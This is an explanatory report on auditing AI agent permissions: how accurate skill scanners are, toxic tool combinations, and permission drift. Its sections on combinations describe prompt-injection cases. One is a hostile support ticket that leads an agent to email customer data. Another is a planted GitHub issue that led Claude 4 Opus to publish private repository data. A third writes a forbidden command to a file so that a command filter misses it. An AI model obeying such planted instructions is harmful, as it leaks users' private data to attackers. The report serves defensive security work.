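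The test's small sample does not explain the gap. The test included only 100 harmless skills, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, but even at 3%, precision on public skills would be under 80%. For the audit to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.6%, a tenth of what the test found.

A more likely explanation is that harmless public skills are much simpler than harmless test skills. Wu and colleagues chose the test skills to cover a range of categories and of operations such as network access and running commands. The 200 test skills contain 2,113 actions, or more than ten each, while the 68,312 public skills contain 77,190, or about one each. A skill with no sensitive actions cannot cause a false alarm, and 88% of the public skills had no candidates. Pandey and colleagues gave half of their skills an exposure score of zero, and describe these as prose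 guidance, reference material and style guides.

Counting false alarms by action removes most of the discrepancy. In the test, SkillScope wrongly flagged 21 of 1,824 harmless actions, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would raise about 800 false alarms on the roughly 70,000 harmless actions in the public skills. Even if each one fell in a different skill, they would make up 12% of the 6,590 findings, for a precision of about 88%.

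The audit may also have been too favourable. The reviewers worked from material that SkillScope had assembled, including its explanation of why each action was excessive, which could have inclined them to agree. They looked only at skills that SkillScope had flagged, so the audit doesn't measure what SkillScope missed. Still, a precision of around 90% on the public skills seems more believable than 63%.

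Nobody has audited the static variant in this way. If its false-positive rate also fell to a tenth of the test figure, its precision on public skills would be about 78% instead of 26%. The true precision could be between these figures or outside them, because a judge without data from running the skill may make different mistakes on simple skills.

An administrator should therefore be wary of both sets of figures. If a company has already discarded the style guides and is checking only skills that run commands and contact outside services, its collection is more like the test set, and its false-positive rates may be closer to 6% and 25%. Its precision will then depend on how many of those skills are over-privileged.

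### The same scanners on other collections

A scanner's error rates in detecting malicious skills can differ widely from one collection to another. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that SkillFortify, a static scanner, had a recall of 92.59% on its makers' own benchmark. In one test in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), SkillFortify's recall was 55.3%, and it flagged 42.1% of the harmless skills.

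The SkillFortify paper gives a mathematical argument that each of the tool's findings is a genuine capability violation. This could be true despite the high false-positive rate. If harmless skills often do more than they declare, as Pandey and colleagues found, a scanner could correctly identify a violation but wrongly treat the skill as malicious.

Its makers also report a lower recall of 84.44% for MCP configurations. A configuration entry may consist of one command and its arguments, which gives a scanner much less to analyse than a page of instructions. This matters for checks before deployment, when an administrator may have only the configuration.

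Results for Cisco's Skill Scanner varied even more. It flagged 81 of the 100 over-privileged skills in SkillScope's test, but a local configuration found only 6.5% of the malicious skills in *MaliciousSkillBench*, while flagging 0.4% of the harmless ones. The settings probably account for much of the difference. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for the tools that use a language model, while a local configuration may well run without one. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular configuration and set of skills.

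Scanners seldom flag the same skills on real marketplaces. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skill versions and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one of them. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners and found only 33 skills that all five flagged. The scanners therefore cannot all be accurate detectors of the same thing, but their disagreement does not show which are wrong.

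Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The labellers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy or money, but not merely because it could do something sensitive. This standard is broader than excess permission, but closer to it than a test for malice would be. The table gives the results for the three scanners that ClawHub uses. One of them, VirusTotal, combines the findings of many antivirus engines.

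| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The static analyser's warnings were correct about as often as those of SkillScope's static judge, but the analyser missed nearly four-fifths of the skills it should have flagged. The labellers would have flagged 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. These rates are for 276 skills whose exact files were still available, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

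VirusTotal did even worse in *AgentTrap* (2026), where it flagged none of 91 malicious skill tasks. The best outside static scanner flagged 50. Antivirus engines mostly look for known harmful code, but a skill can do harm through ordinary instructions. *SkillsMetric* (2026) gives the example of deleting a projects folder, where the command looks the same in an attack as in a legitimate clean-up.

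Excess permissions are a milder form of the same problem. As with repo-assistant's report, the code does not show whether the user wanted the action, so a scanner that checks only the code must either flag every such skill or pass them all. In the ClawHub sample, the labellers thought 69 of the 180 skills (38%) needed a closer look. A checker that treated every sign of a privilege as a warning would have flagged 85% of the registry.

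## Can a checker find permissions that are dangerous only in combination?

A checker that subtracts the permissions an agent needs from those it has considers each permission separately, so it can't detect a danger that comes from several needed permissions together. Suppose the shop changes the support agent's purpose from drafting replies to sending them. The agent then needs ticket_read, order_read and mail_send, and once the administrator has removed everything else, the checker will report no excess. But strangers write the tickets, the orders contain private data, and the agent can email that data outside the company. A stranger could submit a ticket that tells the agent to look up another customer's order and email the details to an outside address.

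Reviewing servers one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and confirmed only two whose own tools could take in a stranger's text, read private data and send that data out. A reviewer looking for all three abilities in a single server would approve the other 1,358, but an agent connected to three of those servers could easily have all three abilities.

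### How a ticket becomes an instruction

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the ticket as one sequence. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell which ones come from someone entitled to give them. He had earlier named this problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command.

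Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it is misled into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The stranger has no access to the order database, but the agent does, and its request passes every access check because it carries a valid credential. Skills can create the same confusion. According to *SkillsMetric*, the software that runs skills passes their written instructions to the model as if they were user messages, so a third party's text gets the same standing as the user's own request.

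### Labelling tools and counting paths

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison, turns a similar list into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so it covers a hostile ticket that makes the support agent delete other tickets, even though no data leaves the company.

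To apply either rule before deployment, a checker labels each tool. For data theft, the support agent's original seven tools would get these labels:

| Tool | Takes in strangers' text | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket_read | Yes | Yes, customers' details | No |
| order_read | No | Yes | No |
| mail_send | No | No | Yes |
| web_fetch | Yes | No | Yes, in the address it requests |
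| shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| mail_draft | No | No | Only if a person sends the draft |
| ticket_delete | No | No | No |

The checker then searches for paths that lead from a stranger's text, through private data, to an outward channel. This search is simple within one agent because the model reads every tool's result and writes every tool's arguments, so anything one tool returns can end up in a call to another. A path exists whenever the agent has at least one tool with each label. The number of paths is the product of the three counts, which here is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

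The count also shows which tools matter. The shell is part of 19 of the 27 paths, web_fetch of 15 and mail_send of 9. Removing only mail_send, the obvious choice, would leave 18 paths. Web_fetch is riskier than it looks because whoever runs a website receives the full address of each request, and the agent could put a customer's details in that address. Willison argues that the ways to send data out are almost limitless, and include loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

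If the agent is meant to draft replies, removing the three tools leaves no path. If it is meant to send them, removing the shell and web_fetch still leaves two paths, and the agent needs every tool on both.

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, calls its version of this method toxic flow analysis. The program builds a graph of the possible sequences of an agent's tool calls, and records how trustworthy each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is and whether the tool could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would break a security rule. The analysis can also use records from deployed agents.

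Some dangerous combinations don't involve data theft. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool rejects commands containing dangerous words, such as the name of the delete command, but it doesn't check the contents of files that a command runs. An attacker can therefore use the second tool to write the forbidden command to a file, then use the first to run that file. An ordinary code analyser finds no connection between the tools because neither one's code calls the other, and they are connected only when a user or a model calls them in that order.

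### Would labels have caught the GitHub attack?

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a leak of this kind with GitHub's official MCP server and test repositories. The user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem by filing an issue. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow".

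*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, points out that the agent could reach the private repositories because the GitHub MCP server works through the user's account. None of the tools was malicious, and the attack did not depend on a bug in the server.

A checker with correct labels would have flagged this configuration because it lets the agent read strangers' text in issues, read private data in private repositories, and send data out through pull requests on public repositories. Invariant Labs found the problem with its own automated analyser but does not report how many harmless configurations the analyser also flagged.

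Tools are hard to label correctly. The risk of a tool that opens pull requests can be easy to miss because a pull request looks like ordinary programming work. The same tool may read files in both public and private repositories, so whether it needs the private-data label depends on the user's token. A checker that ignores the token would also warn users whose tokens reach only public code.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a language model can assign the three labels from tool descriptions. Across 12,230 tools, its labels had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0%, measured against the majority view of three reviewers. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

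Errors also accumulate along a path, because a correct warning needs three correct labels. Precision was 86.5% for taking in outside text, 85.4% for accessing private data and 81.1% for sending data out. If the errors are independent, all three labels would be correct on only about 60% of the paths that a checker flags. Recall falls much less, since under the same assumption all three tools would be identified on about 95% of real paths.

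After running the tools, they labeled 18 of the 20 tools for Gitee, another code-hosting service, as taking in outside text, and none as reading private data or sending data out. If the Gitee server can read private repositories and open pull requests, as GitHub's can, a checker using these labels would find no path in it and miss the same attack.

### Paths through a second agent

A dangerous path can also run through two agents that each look safe. Suppose the support agent drafts replies and writes notes to a shared queue, but has no outward channel. A finance agent reads the queue, looks up payment records and emails suppliers. It never reads anything written directly by a stranger. But a hostile ticket could lead the support agent to write a note containing instructions, which the finance agent might then follow.

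Parisel's theory of least autonomy offers a way to find such connections between agents. It counts the actions of other agents that an agent can influence as part of that agent's authority. A shared resource links agents in one direction, from the one that writes to it to the one that reads it. A communication link counts in both directions, because even an agent that only delegates work gets a reply, and the reply may contain instructions.

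Parisel then measures how far the link reaches across the organisation. The company is drawn as a tree, with departments as branches and resources at the ends. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. For a link through a shared resource, the influence potential Φ is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The influence graph has an arrow from the first agent to the second if such a link exists and Φ is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

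In the example, let Support and Finance be departments at depth 1. The queue and the draft replies belong to Support. The payment records belong to Finance and have the highest sensitivity factor in the example, 1.75. Only the company as a whole contains both departments, so D = 0 and

Φ = 1.75 × 2^−1 = 0.875

With θ set to 0.5, the graph has an arrow from the support agent to the finance agent. It has no arrow back because the finance agent writes nothing that the support agent reads. The support agent's effective authority now includes reading payment records and emailing suppliers. Parisel's model has no labels for strangers' text or outward channels, but an administrator who adds these labels to the combined authority will find the path from one to the other.

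Lowering θ can only add arrows, so a cautious company might choose a low value and accept more warnings. However, the distance can keep a dangerous link out of the graph when the resources involved all belong to one department. Suppose the finance agent is replaced with a newsletter agent that reads only the queue and emails customers. The queue and everything the support agent writes are in Support, so D is at least 1 and Φ is at most 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the graph has no arrow. A hostile ticket could still make the support agent copy an order into the queue for the newsletter agent to send out. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary access controls, so a checker should not rely on the graph alone.

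Parisel illustrates the method with ten invented agents. Five ordered pairs share a resource, and four of those pairs reach the threshold. Parisel does not evaluate the method's accuracy empirically and leaves its precision to future work.

### Does the check flag every useful agent?

An assistant that reads its user's email, knows the user's affairs and sends replies has all three properties, which also make it useful. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that agents already deployed in enterprises often combine the three. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will not fit its rule. A coding agent with a shell fails the check because of that tool alone. If nearly every agent fails, an administrator learns very little from the check about which ones to fix.

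The published counts support this only in part. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, ten servers picked at random would together have all three abilities about 21% of the time. The share among real general-purpose agents is likely to be a good deal higher, for two reasons. People tend to pick servers that complement one another, such as a browser, a file reader and a mailbox. Some abilities also probably went unconfirmed, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't obtain.

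A warning that applies to almost every agent can still be correct each time, but false alarms appear when a checker names particular combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of them. It excluded every skill that had a forbidden combination by itself. The remaining 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of these pairs the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

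A human reviewer then audited 200 of the warnings after two language models had given their opinions. Weighted by how common each combination was, only 18.2% of the warnings described a real risk (95% interval 11% to 27%). If the checker missed no risky pairs, its false-positive rate was about 19%. For an agent with 20 typical skills, which form 190 pairs, an administrator would get about 42 warnings, of which roughly 8 would be real. That is a lot to read, but finding 8 real risks in one agent would make it worthwhile.

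Pandey and colleagues had a similar problem within single skills. Most of their static warnings about sensitive data crossing a trust boundary came from skills that had the parts of such a path, but the researchers observed no data moving along it.

### Asking whether the tools really connect

A checker is more precise if it does more than look for a dangerous combination of abilities. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, a program that connects two skills only if the second accepts the kind of data the first produces, the agent can see the first skill's output, the agent can supply the second skill's input, and the skills' own files contain evidence for both. KnotScryer then searches for paths from private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation. Finally, it checks that a marker can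 travel the whole path and has a language model judge whether a plausible task would link the skills.

In one example, one skill inspects projects on the code-hosting service GitLab, and another installs and runs projects. Instructions in a public issue can lead an agent using the first skill to use the second and run an attacker's program. ClawHub had labelled both skills clean.

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a comparable program for MCP servers. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses or needs, such as a file. The program then looks for chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a harmful operation. Filters remove proposals that the code doesn't support.

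Both studies compared their full method with a simpler one:

| Check | How researchers confirmed a warning | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, pairs of capabilities | A person audited the evidence | 18.2% |
| Matching tags, in the KnotScryer study | Attacks on a working agent | 16.5% |
| KnotScryer | Attacks on a working agent | 85.6% |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | Analysts ran the tools in a sandbox | 27 of 96 (28%) |
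| SCAN-MCP | Analysts ran the tools in a sandbox | 19 of 20 (95%) |

Between 72% and 84% of the warnings from the three simple checks were wrong, a surprisingly narrow range given that the studies used different skills, servers and standards of proof. Most warnings from the more careful checks were right, so looking for combinations doesn't seem to inherently cause a high rate of false alarms.

The 95%, however, comes from 20 warnings, and the 19 confirmed chains were on only nine servers. Analysts called the tools themselves, so the result shows that the chains can do harm, but not that a hostile message would lead a model to call the tools in that order. The harm seems to require the combination, since running the last tool alone never produced it. SCAN-MCP covers only tools on the same server, so it excludes paths like the one from a mailbox to a separate file server.

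The filters removed 68 false alarms but also 8 chains that analysts had confirmed. None of the studies could count the dangerous combinations that every method missed, so the methods' recall is unknown. Neither Invariant Labs nor Meta gave accuracy figures when announcing its method.

### Ranking paths and breaking them

An administrator could rank paths by urgency, placing one higher if strangers can easily write to its source, if its data is very sensitive, or if the agent can send data to any destination it chooses. Paths whose tools are used for the same kind of work probably deserve priority too. Zhao and colleagues tried ten three-tool paths ten times each and stole data in 36 of the 100 attempts. A common path, from a web page through a local file to Gmail, worked eight of ten times. One that combined web pages, work plans and the names of music collections never worked, apparently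 because the model had no natural reason to use those tools together.

An agent's model resisting prompt injection in tests is a weak reason to rank a path lower. In a further test of the Gmail path, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the planted instructions. But 75 failed attempts are still compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 4%, and the test used only three styles of prompt. An attacker can send thousands of tickets and vary the wording. The administrator may also switch to a cheaper model later without repeating the check.

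*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues that the connections between skills depend on the current task and session, so a fixed graph of everything installed can't show how risky a particular path is. Before deployment, a checker has to assume that any of the agent's tools might be used together in one session. A company can narrow that assumption by splitting the work between sessions, for example by having one session read the web without access to private data. But if that session passes its notes to another that does have access, the path exists again, as it did with the shared queue.

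Removing any one of a path's three parts breaks it. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person approve what it sends. Meta warns that people may approve without looking, and says its rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. After the GitHub demonstration, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan blocks leaks of those secrets, but it would probably have missed the salary in the demonstration, which is not a credential.

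To prevent the leak in the support agent that sends its own replies, the administrator would have to let mail_send write only to the customer who opened the ticket, and limit both order_read and ticket_read to that customer's own records. Restricting mail_send alone would stop the agent from emailing an outside address, but the attacker may be the customer who opened the ticket.

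## How long does a clean check stay valid?

Once an administrator has removed the support agent's excess tools and broken its dangerous paths, the configuration is clean, but only as of that day. Permissions often grow faster than need, which is known as permission creep. Excess is authority beyond need, so it can increase when the agent gains authority or when it needs less of what it has. Comparing the old configuration with the new one can reveal some gains in authority, but not a fall in need, which may leave the configuration unchanged.

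### Permission creep in Android apps

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years for each app. The apps added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes in Android itself accounted for only 14 of the additions and 5 of the removals, under 2% of the total, so developers were mostly requesting more of the permissions that already existed.

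An added permission isn't excessive if a new feature in the app uses it. To look for excess, Wei and colleagues ran Stowaway, which compares the permissions an app requests with those its code can use. By this measure, 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged, 25.2% began that way and stayed so, and 11.6% stopped being over-privileged. The share of over-privileged apps rose from about 37% to about 45%, and most of the apps that were over-privileged at the end had been so from the start.

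These percentages may overstate the trend. Felt and colleagues built Stowaway's permission map for Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions, but the study included versions up to 4.0.3, which had 165. If Wei and colleagues used the map unchanged, Stowaway would have reported any permission introduced after 2.2 as unneeded, even if the app used it. One sign of this is that the permission for near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payments, was among the five most often added by apps that became over-privileged, and Android introduced it in version 2.3.

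Such errors would affect later versions of an app and make it look as though it had become over-privileged. The effect is probably limited, because Android reserved most of its new permissions for phone makers. It doesn't change the counts of 857 and 183, which come from the apps' manifests. But a checker for agents could make the same mistake if its table of scopes and operations is older than the service it describes.

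### How an agent changes after review

An agent can gain authority without any change to its configuration file, unlike an Android app of that period, which could gain a permission only through an update.

A server may change its tools after they pass a check. Desktop Commander, an MCP server, has a tool that runs commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 also accepts an argument named shell, which selects the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a rule written for one interpreter about which commands may run no longer determines what can run once the agent picks the interpreter. All the old calls still work, so a developer who tests only for compatibility would see no problem.

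Users also give standing approvals: when a coding agent asks to run a command, the user can choose to allow that kind of command from then on. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that many create blanket rules for convenience, such as one allowing all shell commands. Claude Code drops the broadest of these rules when it enters auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to drop is incomplete.

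People seem to approve more as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Some of that difference may arise because people who trust the agent are more likely to keep using it. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In the same survey, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission at all.

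A credential's scope can widen too. Suppose the support agent's database account also runs a nightly stock report, and a colleague gives the account the right to delete orders so that the report can clear out test data. The agent's credential now has that right, although nobody has changed the agent. A token's scope can widen more gradually. If a client requests scopes only as it needs them, as MCP's guidance recommends, after several approvals its token may permit much more than the one the administrator checked.

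Skills change when their authors revise the instructions or scripts, and an agent's owners sometimes give it a new purpose. *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, 2026) describes a fictional agent that writes quarterly audit reports. It starts with permission to read finance data and cloud costs and to write a summary. Over three months, its developers add access to pay data, a connection to a tax-filing service and the ability to send email. Each addition looks reasonable by itself, but together they would let the agent email employees' pay details to an outsider.

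A checker will report all three of the audit agent's new permissions as excessive if the agent's written purpose hasn't been updated. If someone has rewritten the purpose to cover staff costs, tax and emailing reports, the checker will report none of them, even though the agent is just as dangerous.

An agent's needs can also shrink. If the shop moves questions about orders to a separate agent, the support agent no longer needs order_read but keeps the same tools and credentials. A server may also withdraw a tool while the token behind it still permits the same operations, which leaves more of the agent's credential unused.

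### How often servers and skills change

An MCP server's tools change a great deal over time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%, and the average number of tools per server had risen.

Two studies of MCP's public registry give rates of change that look very different. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. It also found that 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these were reworded descriptions, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote endpoint to a different host. Kraishan doesn't claim that these moves were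 malicious, but a client can't distinguish a routine migration from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and about 19% within 89 days. Kraishan's figure, which covers a period of up to eleven months, is 51.1%, but much of the gap arises because it counts only servers with more than one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers in that census, it is 21%.

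Bharti also shows why a daily rate is a poor guide to how long a check lasts. The median share of entries that changed in a day was 1.465%. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

which is three times the measured figure. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

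But an agent usually depends on several servers. If ten servers change independently at the measured rate of 11.9%, the chance that at least one entry changes within 30 days is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. For the descriptions alone, which change at 3.3% a month, it is about 29%.

These rates are only loosely related to changes in an agent's authority. Many changes to an entry, such as a new version number, don't affect what the agent can do. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a server can add a powerful tool without changing its entry.

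Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published from January 2025 to September 2026, and compared each tool's input specification in successive releases. They found 907 new tools and 1,197 changes to existing ones. In 580 of the changes, every old call remained valid, and 412 of those 580 made the tool accept something new. Many of the additions were presumably harmless, such as a limit on the number of results. But at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose identity it uses or how it runs. The sample isn't representative of all servers, and a few servers account for most of the 76 changes.

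Skills differ widely in how often they change. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software-engineering skills it collected from ClawHub had not been updated since their first release. Skills that do change tend to change again soon. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub with more than three commits (recorded changes) each and found that 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one.

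As with phone apps, additions to agent skills outnumber removals. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills. The number of detected shell commands rose in 12% of the skills and fell in 4%. The number of fields that control how a skill loads, such as allowed-tools, rose in 8% and fell in 3%. The command figures are probably too low, because the program that counted commands found only about 13% of those in a hand-checked sample. The control fields include one that only lets a user call the skill by name, so fewer than 8% of the skills may have gained a permission this way.

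### Pinning versions and fingerprinting tools

The simplest way to keep a check valid is to prevent changes. An administrator can pin a local server to the version that passed. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so someone still has to review and approve updates from time to time.

Pinning doesn't work as well when a server depends on an outside service. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 MCP servers over 77 days and found that seven tools drifted from their original responses, although every recorded server version stayed the same. An unchanged version number is therefore weak evidence that a tool still behaves as it did during the check. A different response doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has become more powerful, since the data behind it may have changed.

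A checker can use a fingerprint to detect a changed tool definition, regardless of the version number. It runs the tool's name, description and input specification through a hash function, which turns them into a short string, and stores that string as the fingerprint. If any character in those fields changes, the string changes too, and the checker can suspend the tool until a person approves the new definition.

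Few products seem to ask for a new approval when a tool's inputs widen. Ameur and colleagues examined eight clients, software kits and scanners in September 2026 and found none that does, though they could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. Visual Studio Code ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval stays valid after any change that keeps the name. Similarly, a list of allowed tools blocks new tools but doesn't stop existing ones from widening.

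Fingerprints also trigger many warnings about harmless edits. Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have required a new approval across their 39 servers. They left out the 907 new tools, which count as new authority under every rule.

| Rule for asking again | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description or inputs | 2,004 |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 |
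| The tool may accept something it did not accept before | 645 |
| An old call may stop working | 617 |

A rule based on compatibility requires a new check slightly less often than the method in *SchemaCaps*, which compares what the tool accepts, but it flags the wrong changes. It would have let through, without a new check, all 412 compatible changes that widened what a tool accepts.

### Comparing authority at each change

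The method of Ameur and colleagues applies set subtraction to successive versions of a tool. Let V(S) be the set of argument values that a tool accepts under its input specification S, leaving out any arguments the administrator has marked as harmless. An approval carries over to the new specification S′ only if

V(S′) ⊆ V(S)

so that everything the new version accepts was already possible under the old one. In Desktop Commander, the shell argument went from always absent to any text at all, so the approval lapses. If a new version instead makes an optional argument compulsory, some old calls will fail, but the agent gains nothing and the approval stands. The approvals that carry over can't add up to a wider tool, because if each set lies within the one before it, the last lies within the first.

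A developer can defeat this comparison by starting with a tool that accepts any extra argument, since arguments added later then won't count as new. Some Android developers may similarly have requested permissions early so that later updates would install automatically.

Comparing tool definitions cannot detect a change in behaviour if the definition stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that when an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. A fingerprint would probably reveal that change, because the tool's definition also changed. But two successive releases of the reference server for Git had the same relevant definition, so a fingerprint would show no difference between them.

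Comparing credentials as well as tools is therefore useful, because a credential limits what a tool can do no matter how the server behaves. If AWS policies control the credential, the administrator can use a solver to compare the new policy with the last approved one. For the support agent's database account, this comparison would reveal the new right to delete orders, even though the agent's files had not changed.

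A skill's instructions need checking too. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes EvolutionGuard, which compares each update with the previous version and flags new high-risk permissions or privileged tools. It also uses a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to flag updates whose instructions have changed substantially while the description has barely changed. This could catch an update that adds a new action in plain English without requesting another tool. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which every modified skill must pass verification again before the next session.

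A reviewer should still check an update that its author calls a security improvement. Huang and colleagues tested 876 such changes to skills with two scanners. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Most changes left both counts the same, though some of these may have fixed problems that neither scanner detects.

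Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of registry servers with the most past description changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed in a later period. Most of the servers it missed had no earlier changes to rank them by. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole registry periodically. A company with a few dozen servers could probably apply both rules to its tool definitions and credentials.

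But comparisons with the last approved version would never have flagged the 25.2% of Android apps that were over-privileged from the start and stayed that way. They also miss permissions that an agent no longer needs. To find either kind of excess, someone has to recheck the agent's permissions against what it currently needs.

### Expiring credentials and usage records

An expiry date can force that comparison. If the support agent's database credential expires every 90 days, somebody has to decide whether to renew it, even if nothing about the agent has changed. This only helps if a person makes the decision. Many OAuth access tokens expire within hours, but the client can often obtain a new one with the same scopes without anyone's approval. The short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't prevent permission creep.

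Usage records, such as AWS's reports of unused permissions, provide evidence for deciding which permissions to remove. Removing the ones an agent has not used is a good way to eliminate those it no longer needs, but it can also eliminate those it needs only rarely.

Suppose the support agent can read an archive of old orders but uses it only on 15 January each year, when the company's auditor files a ticket about past sales. An administrator who reviews the last 90 days of records on a randomly chosen date has about a 25% chance (90/365) of seeing the archive in use. Otherwise, the permission will look unnecessary. A full year of records is enough if the auditor files on time. If the next ticket comes a week late, a review during that week will find no use in the previous 365 days, so 13 months of records would be safer.

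Some needs arise at random times. If product recalls or serious frauds require the archive once a year on average, the chance of seeing no use in t years is e^(−t).

| Records reviewed | Needed every 15 January: chance of no recorded use | Needed at random, once a year on average: chance of no recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 75% | 78% |
| 1 year | 0% | 37% |
| 3 years | 0% | 5% |

Few agents have three years of records, and those that do have probably changed their tools, model or purpose in the meantime.

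Usage records can also make excessive permissions look necessary. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, many models used a broad tool when a narrow one was sufficient. If the support agent did the same, an administrator who relied on its records would keep the broad tool and remove the narrow one. Checking the records against the agent's stated purpose reduces both kinds of error. The support agent's purpose includes reading orders, which is a reason to ask about the archive before removing access to it, even after a year without use.

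## What does running the agent reveal that inspection misses, and the reverse?

Usage records show which permissions an agent used during real work. A dynamic test produces similar records before deployment, on tasks a tester chooses. These records show which tool the model selected, which arguments it supplied, and how it responded to tool errors or hostile instructions in documents.

Running the agent shows how the model uses its tools, which configuration files don't record. A static check of the support agent can establish that order_read accepts any order number, but only a run shows whether the model looks up just the order that a ticket concerns or the customer's other purchases too. A tester can also write a hostile ticket, much as Invariant Labs wrote a hostile GitHub issue, and see whether the model obeys it. Running the tools or skills can correct a static check's mistakes, as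 it did in the tests of mcp-sec-audit and SkillScope.

A test gives almost no information about a permission the agent didn't use. If 100 sample tickets never lead the support agent to call ticket_delete, that tool won't appear in the log, but the agent can still call it on the next ticket.

### How often agents choose a broader tool than they need

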